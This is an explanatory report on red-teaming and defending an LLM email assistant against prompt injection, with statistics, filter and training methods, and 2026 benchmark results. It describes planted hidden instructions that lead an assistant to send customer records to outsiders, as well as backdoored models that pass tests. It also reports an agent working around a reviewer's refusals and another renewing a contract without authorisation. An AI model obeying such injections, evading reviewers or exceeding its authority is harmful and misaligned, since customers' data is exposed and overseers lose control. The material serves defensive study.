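Majumdar and colleagues recommend that everyone with a stake in a system say at the outset what it must not be allowed to do, because this often brings out unspoken assumptions. For the email assistant, the testers start from the company's written rule that a customer's record may leave the company only if it goes to that customer. They put a unique made-up account number in every record to make breaches easy to spot. An attempt succeeds if a customer's number appears in a message to anyone outside the company other than that customer.

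**Where untrusted content gets in.** The testers list six routes:

- the body of an incoming email, including hidden text
- an attachment
- a shared document
- a field that customers fill in themselves, such as a delivery note
- the assistant's memory, if a stranger's email can influence what it saves
- text from a web page that a staff member pastes into a request

For each of the six routes, the testers write five attacks. One gives a plain order, another poses as the IT department, and a third splits the instruction in two. They run each attack ten times, since a model may respond differently to the same text, for a total of 300 attempts. They also run ordinary tasks, such as resending an invoice to a customer who asks for it, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass every attack test but be useless.

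Testers have to check that each attack reached the model. For example, if a mail search never returned the malicious email, the attempt failed for a reason unrelated to security, and testers shouldn't count it.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack worked. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, who described answers that open with a refusal and then comply, and attacks that work in one run but not in the next. One practitioner found that a checker that looks for harmful words raised false alarms and missed successful attacks.

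Testers of the email assistant can avoid much of this trouble by judging the assistant by its actions. If it writes "I can't share customer records" but the log shows that it sent one anyway, the attack succeeded. Searching outgoing mail for account numbers will miss any that the assistant spelled out in words, so someone should also read a sample of the messages.

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that this rate describes a single session and may not be reproducible, and that it can mislead if the attacks don't fit the application. Suppose 3 of 30 well-chosen attacks on the email assistant succeed, a rate of 10%. If the testers add 270 requests for bomb recipes, all of which the rented model refuses, the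 rate drops to 1%, even though the same 3 attacks still work.

Srivastava and colleagues say that red teaming has to be repeated, especially when the application's structure changes. For the email assistant, reasons to retest would include a new model version from the provider, edited instructions, an extra tool and access to another shared folder. Each time, the testers rerun every attack that ever worked. They also add new ones, because the developers have seen the old attacks and may have fixed only those exact wordings.

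Rerunning an attack ten times may not be enough to confirm a repair. If the attack worked in about half of all runs before the repair, ten failures in a row afterwards are convincing, since the attack would fail that many times in a row against an unrepaired system only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). But if the attack worked in only a tenth of runs, it would fail ten times in a row against an unrepaired system about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Testers would need 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

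### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose all 300 attempts fail. In the simplest model, every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that all of them fail is then

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is about 0.01. If the true success rate were above 1%, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

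An attacker with a one per cent chance of success per attempt will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For the email assistant, 100 attempts means 100 emails, which cost a stranger almost nothing to send.

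| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

A company would need to run about 30,000 test attacks, all unsuccessful, to conclude that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. At ten seconds each, a program could run them in three and a half days, but coming up with 30,000 attacks that really differ from one another is much harder.

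### Why real attempts break the model

The 300 attempts in the example were 30 attacks run ten times each. If each attack always gives the same result when repeated, the testers have learned no more than they would from 30 attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point about "best-of-N" attacks, in which an attacker tries *N* times and keeps the first success. Suppose researchers have stored *M* attempts at one harmful request, of which *k* succeeded. The probability that a random selection of *N* of them includes at least one success is

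1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 100 stored attempts, two successes and a selection of ten, the result is about 19%. The formula is exact for the stored attempts. It describes a real attacker's chances only if those attempts were genuinely different, which requires some randomness either in how the attack varies its wording or in how the target and its defences respond. Three hundred copies of one email to a model that always gives the same answer amount to a single test.

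Attacks also differ in how well they work, and an average success rate doesn't show this. An average of 1% could mean that every email has a 1% chance of working, or that one email in a hundred works every time. The second case is worse once an attacker finds that email, because they can reuse it and share it.

With enough data, researchers can allow for some of this variation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a method for predicting the result of many attack attempts from a small test. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, researchers used measurements at 200 attempts to forecast that an attacker would need 466 to reach a 95% success rate. The measured number was 484. The forecast was close, but it only covered more attempts at the same kind of attack. The method can't predict how well a new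 kind of attack would work.

Real attackers come up with new ideas, particularly after a failure. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who knows about a defence and changes the attack until it gets through. If an AI assistant responds to the first email with a refusal, the attacker can use that response to revise the next one. The chance of success may therefore rise with each attempt, in which case a test that uses a fixed list of attacks will understate the danger.

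A success rate alone also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) therefore limits each test to a maximum number of strategies and a maximum number of conversational turns per strategy. It measures how soon the first success comes, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Two versions of the email assistant might both fail against a fifth of all strategies, one after two messages and the other after forty. The success rate is the same for both, but the company has a better chance of noticing an attack on the second.

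After a test, the provider updates the model, and customers and strangers keep adding text that nobody has tested. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's safety training, and in which even harmless examples could weaken it. A company that fine-tunes its model on old customer mail can't assume that its earlier test results still hold.

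### Testing inside organisations

In January 2025, Microsoft published eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 of its generative AI products. According to Srivastava and colleagues, these include that automation increases coverage, that human oversight is still essential, and that red teaming differs fundamentally from benchmarking. The account draws on a lot of practical work, but Microsoft is describing its own programme, and the lessons do not measure how many flaws the testers missed.

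Testers interviewed outside that programme described much less favourable conditions. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. Eleven said that red teaming came after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem requires expensive rework and delays the product.

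One tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should "let the blue team [the system's defenders] win". Another tester, who worked for an outside firm, found that his team could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather forecasting system. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

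In one case, testing put pressure on a release. A tester of an app for virtually trying on clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store. Apple, an outside company, could refuse the app.

Outside rules narrowed the tests at other organisations. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms for writing prompts to test whether a government chatbot would reproduce them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety so that regulators would target another company.

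Ren and colleagues recruited through professional networks and participants' own contacts, so the interviews show how such pressure works but not how common it is. The study also focused on harm to users from generated content, which is partly a different job from preventing the theft of customer records. That focus probably affects what the testers said about automation. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, and one explained that judging harmful content often takes human thinking. A program can check whether a particular account number left the company much more reliably than it can judge whether content is harmful.

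Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied an earlier stage by interviewing people who make the datasets that testers and benchmark designers use. They invited 76 people behind published red teaming datasets, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Of the 22 who agreed, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers left out work on security exploits. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how companies decide on a release, but a company that buys a scanner or quotes a benchmark score may well depend on datasets like those the participants made.

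Nineteen of the 22 looked only at single prompts with single answers, although several pointed out that a model can refuse a request at first and give way later in a conversation. Ten reused existing datasets, usually along with their definitions of harm. One practitioner found that many entries in BeaverTails, a well-known dataset, described the same harmful action in different words. A model that refuses a thousand such prompts may therefore have passed far fewer than a thousand different tests. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

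Feffer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how red teaming affects releases. They examined six public exercises. Five tested individual models or products (Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude), and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. The developers instead proposed or made changes, but published so little about them that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the problems had been fixed.

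Feffer and colleagues found these cases, which date from 2023 or earlier, by searching public reports. Such a search would probably miss a model that a company quietly dropped after testing. Still, the researchers point out that internal testers may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while external testers, who are freer to recommend it, often lack the power to block one.

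### "It passed red teaming, so it is safe to release"

This argument sounds like one step, but it needs at least six premises.

1. **The testers attacked the system that will go live.** Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming examines the model and neglects the system around it. A test of the rented model alone can't show that the email assistant's key opens the whole customer database.
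2. **They tried what real attackers will try, with similar resources.** In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stick to areas where success came easily. A thief can keep at it for months.
3. **They would have recognised a success.** This is plausible if the goal is a marked account number in an outgoing email. It is much less so if the goal is "harmful" text, on which the practitioners themselves were often unsure.
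4. **The developers repaired what the testers found, and the repairs work.** Someone has to run the attacks again to find out. One expert in the study by Ren and colleagues was told by a manager to skip attacks already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed them.
5. **The system and its attackers will stay much the same.** For a rented model that reads strangers' mail, this is false within weeks.
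6. **The remaining risk is acceptable.** A 1% bound may be fine for an assistant that only suggests replies, and far too high for one that can send customer records on its own. No test can settle this, because it depends on how much damage the company is prepared to risk.

Even if the first five premises held, the conclusion would still be a prediction from a sample. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem to ordinary software testing. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 30 independent branches give over a billion paths, too many for testers to run. To infer the program's reliability from the paths they did run, testers have to assume something about how errors are spread over the rest. They have to make a similar assumption about a language model's answers to text it hasn't yet seen. This inference is even less reliable if someone has poisoned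 the model to misbehave only on a secret cue, because the model can then behave perfectly throughout the test.

For these reasons, critics describe some red teaming as security theatre, a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience. Feffer and colleagues say this of treating red teaming as a cure for every possible risk, and say that public discussion of red teaming does more to calm regulators than to solve the problem. Spelda and Stritecky go further, arguing that developers can't guarantee safety with the tools they have, and that testing instead makes their safety claims acceptable. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, repairs the flaws and checks the repairs.

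Red teaming does find real flaws. Feffer and colleagues note that in all six of their cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they recommend doing it alongside other evaluations. A successful attack is much better evidence than a failed one. If a single email gets the assistant to reveal a customer's record, the company knows for certain that this is possible, whatever it assumes about independence or the next attacker.

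Testing also helps a company decide what to repair first. If the testers can extract a customer record by email, make the assistant reveal its instructions and get it to write a rude summary, the company should fix the customer record leak first. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation needn't fix everything its red team finds. It still benefits from knowing the possible failures before deployment, because it can then decide which flaws to leave in place.

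The reply seems right about testing, and the critics seem right about what often happens to the results. The team that paused the weather sensors had found a serious flaw, but the managers' reaction made the exercise theatrical. A company can make this less likely by deciding before the test which results would delay a release. For the email assistant, it might commit to launching without the sending tool if even one customer record reaches an outside address.

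## Filters and model training against malicious instructions

If a test shows that a stranger can use an email to extract a customer record, the developers can try to stop outsiders from misleading the model, or they can limit what a misled model can do. Four measures serve the first purpose: a classifier that checks text before the model reads it, labels that mark text as untrusted, training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in data, and a classifier that checks what the model produces. Both classifiers are filters, which the industry calls guardrails. Providers often combine several measures. Microsoft, for instance, uses hardened system instructions, labels on untrusted text and a detection tool called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

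In a variation on the earlier example, the stranger's email asks about a late order and also contains an instruction hidden in white text. The instruction tells the email assistant to send another customer's record to an outside address. A staff member asks the assistant to answer the email.

### Checking the email before the model reads it

The hosting software fetches the email and reduces it to plain text, so the white letters look like all the others. It then passes the text to an input classifier, often a small language model, which scores how closely the text resembles an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the software withholds the email from the assistant or raises an alarm.

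*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the weaknesses of such filters. Simple filters look for known phrases and miss new wordings. Classifier models recognise more but add delay, and they can become less effective unless someone keeps updating them with new attacks. Neelou and colleagues promote their own framework, which avoids external filters, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks.

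Filters also mistake honest mail for attacks. A customer who writes "Please ignore my previous email and send the parcel to my office" has used words that many attacks contain. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes NotInject, a test set of harmless texts with such trigger words, which researchers built to measure how often a filter wrongly flags them. The paper also points out that the correct classification of a text can depend on the agent reading it. An assistant for security analysts has to read malicious emails, while a travel assistant has no reason to follow the instructions in one.

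Some filters cut out the suspicious passage instead of blocking the whole text. DataFilter, for example, looks at the user's request and the email together and tries to remove only the planted instruction, so the staff member could still answer the question about the late order. In tests by Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, DataFilter protected the agent in 78% of cases. Their own version, which also had a description of the agent's purpose, protected it in 85%.

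### Labelling the email as untrusted

If the stranger's email scores just below the threshold, the hosting software adds it to the model's input between an opening and a closing tag. The system instructions state that everything between the tags is material to work on and never an order.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, reports that Anthropic advises developers to wrap pasted text in tags that carry a random ID. These tags are harder to imitate than fixed ones because an attacker can't know in advance which ID the software will generate. Southern adds that the tags are only one layer of protection.

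Microsoft calls labelling "spotlighting", and Neelou and colleagues list three forms of it. Delimiting puts tags around the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a special character between its words, which reminds the model throughout a long email, not just at the start and end, that the text is untrusted. Encoding rewrites the text in a code the model can read but that doesn't look like ordinary instructions.

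Labels cost almost nothing, and the company can add them to a rented model without anyone's help. But the model may still ignore a label, and how often it does can change between versions.

The software also has to identify which text to label. If the staff member copies the stranger's email into her own request, the hidden instruction appears to come from her. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* warns developers that the company's latest large model may follow instructions in text that a user pasted. A developer can have the chat window mark pasted text, but it can't mark an email that the staff member retypes or summarises.

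### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train a model to treat labelled text as data. Chen and colleagues published two examples in 2025, StruQ and SecAlign.

StruQ uses a program in front of the model to put instructions and data into separate channels, with reserved markers between them. The developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples, until it follows only the instructions in the instruction channel. For the email assistant, a training example might contain the request "summarise this email", an email with a planted order, and a correct answer that only summarises the email.

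SecAlign adds wrong answers. Each training example has one response that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first. This is preference optimisation, and in its common form the training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β · [ log π(*w*|*x*)/π₀(*w*|*x*) − log π(*l*|*x*)/π₀(*l*|*x*) ] )

Here *x* is the request together with the email, *w* is the wanted response and *l* the unwanted one. π(*w*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives the wanted response, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The quantity shrinks only if the wanted response becomes more likely, relative to the unwanted one, than it was at the start. This training only shifts probabilities, so the unwanted response remains possible,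 whereas a parameterised query makes SQL injection impossible.

Large developers now generate the attacks for such training automatically. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, rewarding it for attacks that worked. OpenAI then used those attacks to make other models more resistant. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September, also had this kind of training.

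Neelou and colleagues note that SecAlign-style training adds no delay when the model is in use. However, it requires expensive computing, and developers must repeat it as new attacks appear. A company that rents its model can't do this training itself. For the owner of the email assistant, training is mainly a reason to choose one provider or model version over another.

### Checking what the assistant is about to do

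Suppose the model follows the hidden instruction anyway. It outputs a call to look up the other customer and then a call to send her record to the outside address. An output classifier has more information than the input classifier had, because it can compare the action with the request. The staff member asked for a reply to the man who wrote about his order, but the model's message contains the other customer's data and goes to a different address.

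Some guardrails inspect only the final answer to the user, and by then the assistant may already have sent the record. For an agent, the check has to come after the model chooses an action but before the tool runs. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens each action by a coding agent before it runs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

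Copty and colleagues tested how much it helps to give a classifier a written profile of the agent's purpose. They ran detectors on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Their detector scored 0.949 with the profile and 0.843 without any such context, while AlignmentCheck, a well-known rival, scored 0.909. These scores don't show how many false alarms a company should expect.

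A blocked agent may also try again. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a second model that reviews risky commands and can refuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what agents do after a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra, which OpenAI finished training before it built the test, made no such attempts. The test involved no attacker, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if a malicious email told it to persist.

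### A million documents and a hundred attacks

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose the email assistant reads a million emails and documents in a year, and 100 of them are malicious. If the input classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will catch 95 malicious items and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

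- It catches 95 malicious documents and misses 5.
- It flags 1% of 999,900 harmless documents, which makes 9,999 false alarms.
- Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or 0.94%.

In general, if *b* is the share of documents that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless documents that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

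When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *s*. Catching all 100 malicious documents would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarm rate would almost double that share. For at least half of all alarms to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless document in 10,500.

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, the work takes 336 hours a year, or about nine working weeks. She sees around 40 alarms per working day but a real one only every two or three days, so after a few weeks she will probably dismiss most alarms at a glance. If she overlooks a fifth of the real ones, the company stops 76 out of 100 attacks, although its filter flags 95.

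The company could save her time by letting the software block every flagged message. But nearly 10,000 harmless documents a year would then never reach the assistant, many of them from customers waiting for an answer. Staff would look for a way around the filter, and the easiest is to paste the blocked email into their own request, which also removes the label.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

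| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 1,670 hours |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% | 6 hours |

The best row depends on how much damage one missed attack can do and what happens when an email is flagged. A low threshold is tolerable if the only consequence is that the assistant drafts a reply instead of sending it. Anthropic faced a similar choice with the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to Claude Opus 5.5. The company reports in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives.

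Test results can hide the problem because test sets contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real mail does. A filter might catch 95.3% of bad messages and wrongly block 3.6% of good ones. On a test set where half the messages are bad, about 96% of its alarms would be real. On the million documents above, it would raise about 36,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 380 would be real. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the false alarm rate on ordinary mail, and preferably measure it on the company's own mail.

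### A guardrail in live use at Uber

The two rates in the last example come from a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Guardrail*). A language model receives each request along with a list of tasks the agent is meant to do, and outputs a single token that stands for "allow" or "block". The same model checks the agent's final answer before the user sees it.

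For live traffic, Pal and colleagues report a wrongful block rate under 1% and a wrongful approval rate under 2%. If these rates follow the definitions in Uber's benchmark, the first is a share of legitimate messages and the second a share of messages that the filter should stop. These are a company's figures for its own system, but the method behind them is careful. A stronger model classifies samples of live traffic without access to the filter's decision, and reviewers settle the disagreements and check some of the cases where the two agree.

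The delay is small. On one processor that handled up to 50 requests per second, nine out of ten calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests per second. These times exclude network delay and the rest of the application, and each exchange needs two calls. Uber achieved these times partly because about 93% of the text in every call is the same list and instructions, which the software processes once and reuses.

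To stay fast, the system also rejects any prompt above a certain length without checking it, and 2.1% of production traffic exceeds that length. That share is more than twice the upper limit on false blocks. An email assistant that reads long threads and attachments would exceed such a length limit much more often.

Pal and colleagues also compared several models before choosing one. The smallest took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the model they chose approved 99% to 100%. The chosen model let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A stricter model of similar size let through 7%, but it was slower and blocked up to 4% of legitimate requests. Uber accepted more missed attacks in exchange for speed and fewer false alarms, which is easier to justify for an agent that books rides than for one that can send customer records.

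The most useful result for other companies is that a filter worked much better with a list of permitted tasks than with a list of forbidden things. On a benchmark of messages to four imaginary agents, a filter with only a general description of the agent allowed 25% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of permitted tasks, refined once after reviewing the errors, it allowed 4.7%. With a list of forbidden things instead, it allowed 49%, mainly because it could not recognise harmless requests that were outside the agent's tasks. Using both lists reduced missed messages to 2.0% but raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

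Pal and colleagues assume an attacker who types into the agent's own window and leave out instructions hidden in documents, so they did not test a case like the stranger's email. A list of permitted tasks also suits a narrow agent best. Customers write to a company about almost anything, so a list for incoming mail would have to be either very long or very vague. The filter blocked 92% of messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, as the stranger's email does. But it blocked the whole message, so one planted sentence in a shared file would prevent the assistant from reading any of it.

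### Attack success rates in 2026

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had defeated most published defences of this kind. Developers have since reported much better results for new models, but their tests differ in who attacks, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are turned on.

Several of the figures come from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models. Its benchmark for indirect prompt injection uses attacks selected from its public contests, and the usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports figures from Gray Swan's public tracker, citing TechCrunch.

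Other figures come from the developers' own tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 5 as a browser agent. VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The oldest row comes from Anthropic's test of a browser agent using Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Conditions | Source |
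|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, indirect | Average per attempt | 0.21% | Automated attacks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% | Contest attacks | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | Contest attacks | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's own, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | Anthropic's own software | The Decoder |
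| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | 15 different attacks | UA.News |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | 15 different attacks | UA.News |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own, screen control | 1 | 17.8% | No safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own, screen control | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | With and without safeguards | VentureBeat |
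| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own, browser | 100 per environment, averaged per attack | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards | Adaptive attacker | Anthropic |

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the new model's system card. The company ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

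The choice of model matters a lot. On Gray Swan's tracker, an attacker with 15 tries nearly always succeeds against the Nvidia model but rarely against Google's. Open models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. A company that switches its assistant to an open model to save money may therefore lose more protection than any filter can restore.

Small differences between the best models' scores mean much less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in the comparison that Schneier on Security reproduces, but 27.0% in OpenAI's system card. Both used a Gray Swan benchmark, so the sets of attacks or the model's settings must have differed. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't come from the same test either, though the gap between them looks too wide for that to explain fully.

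A developer's own test can also overstate the robustness of a model that trained against similar attacks. On OpenAI's internal test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a roughly threefold reduction. One measure counts single attempts and the other counts 15, but converting them makes little difference to the comparison. Astra probably learned something general about injections and something more specific about the attacks that OpenAI's attacker tends to produce.

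How an agent operates affects its resistance to malicious instructions as much as the model does. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards, but when it controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The pattern persists in newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model from October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it was weaker than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a graphical screen. An email assistant that calls tools through text is probably safer than one that clicks through a mail program.

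Extra safeguards around the model helped in both tests that measured them. In the browser test, they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the screen-control test, where the attacker had 200 attempts, they cut it only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The tests used different agents and measures, but the results would make sense if safeguards stop most individual attacks and an attacker who keeps trying eventually finds one that works.

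The newest figures measure resistance to known attacks better than resistance to adaptive attackers. People wrote the Gray Swan attacks for contests in the first half of 2026, and the benchmark replays them against models that came out later. An attacker who could study Opus 5 or Astra for a month might do considerably better. None of the percentages is the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about OpenAI's figures. That probability also depends on how many people attack a given company and on what its assistant can access.

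### "The filter blocks 99%, so little risk remains"

Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own evaluation. If every attack had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. With Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%. OpenAI's percentage was therefore too optimistic for Gray Swan's attacks, and a company can't know in advance which set its own attackers will resemble.

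The argument also depends on the remaining 1% being a random sample of all attacks, but an attacker who gets no reply to one email will change it and send another, so the emails that get through are the ones somebody has worked on. These are likely to come from people who want something in particular, such as the client list. A filter could therefore block 99% of attacks but prevent much less than 99% of the damage.

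Finally, the 99% applies only to text the filter checks. If the company checks incoming mail but not shared documents, an attacker who can edit one shared folder can put malicious instructions there without the filter checking them.

Defenders of filters argue that they are useful even if they don't stop every attacker. Filters block the common attacks, which are most attacks, and make the rest harder. Someone who hides the same stock sentence in emails to a thousand companies has little reason to rewrite it for the few that block it. Filters also help against a determined attacker. In Anthropic's browser test, the safeguards lowered the success rate per attack from 8.0% to 1.4%, which would raise the average number of attempts before a success from about 12 to about 70. If someone checks the alarms, seventy strange emails from one sender are much easier to notice than twelve.

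This reply is a convincing reason to have filters and to prefer well-trained models, but it doesn't justify giving the assistant more power because the filter is good, which companies are tempted to do next. If 100 malicious emails a year reach the email assistant and its safeguards stop 99 of them, the remaining one can make the assistant do whatever its tools and credentials allow. If the assistant has a key that opens the whole customer database, that one email is enough for an attacker to take all of it.

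## Limiting what a misled system can reach

An occasional malicious email will still mislead the assistant, so its owner also has to limit what it can do when misled, as OWASP advises. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a sponsor of the OWASP project, says that practitioners' votes and the incident records agree more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk. An owner can reduce an assistant's tools, permissions and autonomy separately.

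### Privilege, identity and isolation

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their principles of computer security in 1975. It is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because an agent chooses its own steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. Its permissions have to depend on the task as well as on the payment system.

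Agent identity means that the agent has its own credentials, separate from any employee's. OpenAI recommends that the identity also record which software is running, which task it is doing and for whom. The customer database can then log that the email assistant read a record for this trainee to answer this message, instead of logging only that a valid key was used to read it. It can also refuse a request that doesn't fit the task.

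Isolation, or sandboxing, means running a program where it can reach only certain files, programs and network addresses. OpenAI warns that the hosting software around a model doesn't provide this by itself. A sandbox also can't stop leaks through a route that it permits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a database agent whose sandboxed code could still leak data through the analyses and charts it produces.

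All three measures limit the harm an outsider can do by misusing the authority of David C's confused deputy. The owner can give the deputy less authority even if nobody can stop it from becoming confused.

### Rebuilding the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant uses one shared key that never expires and lets it read and change the records of all 50,000 customers. The assistant can also email anyone and open any web address. The company makes five changes.

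| Change | Attack it stops | Task it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has only the permissions of the employee it is working for | A trainee asks for a director's client list | Answering mail for a colleague on holiday |
| It can read customer records and stored mail but not change them | Hidden text makes it alter a delivery address or delete a warning | Updating the address of a customer who has moved |
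| Its credentials expire within minutes and work for one task | A thief copies a key and uses it next week | Sorting a month of complaints overnight |
| It can write only to the person it is answering and to approved addresses | Hidden text makes it send a record to an unknown address | Contacting a new supplier |
| It can connect only to the mail server, the database and the model provider | It opens a web address that has customer data hidden in it | Checking a parcel on the courier's website |

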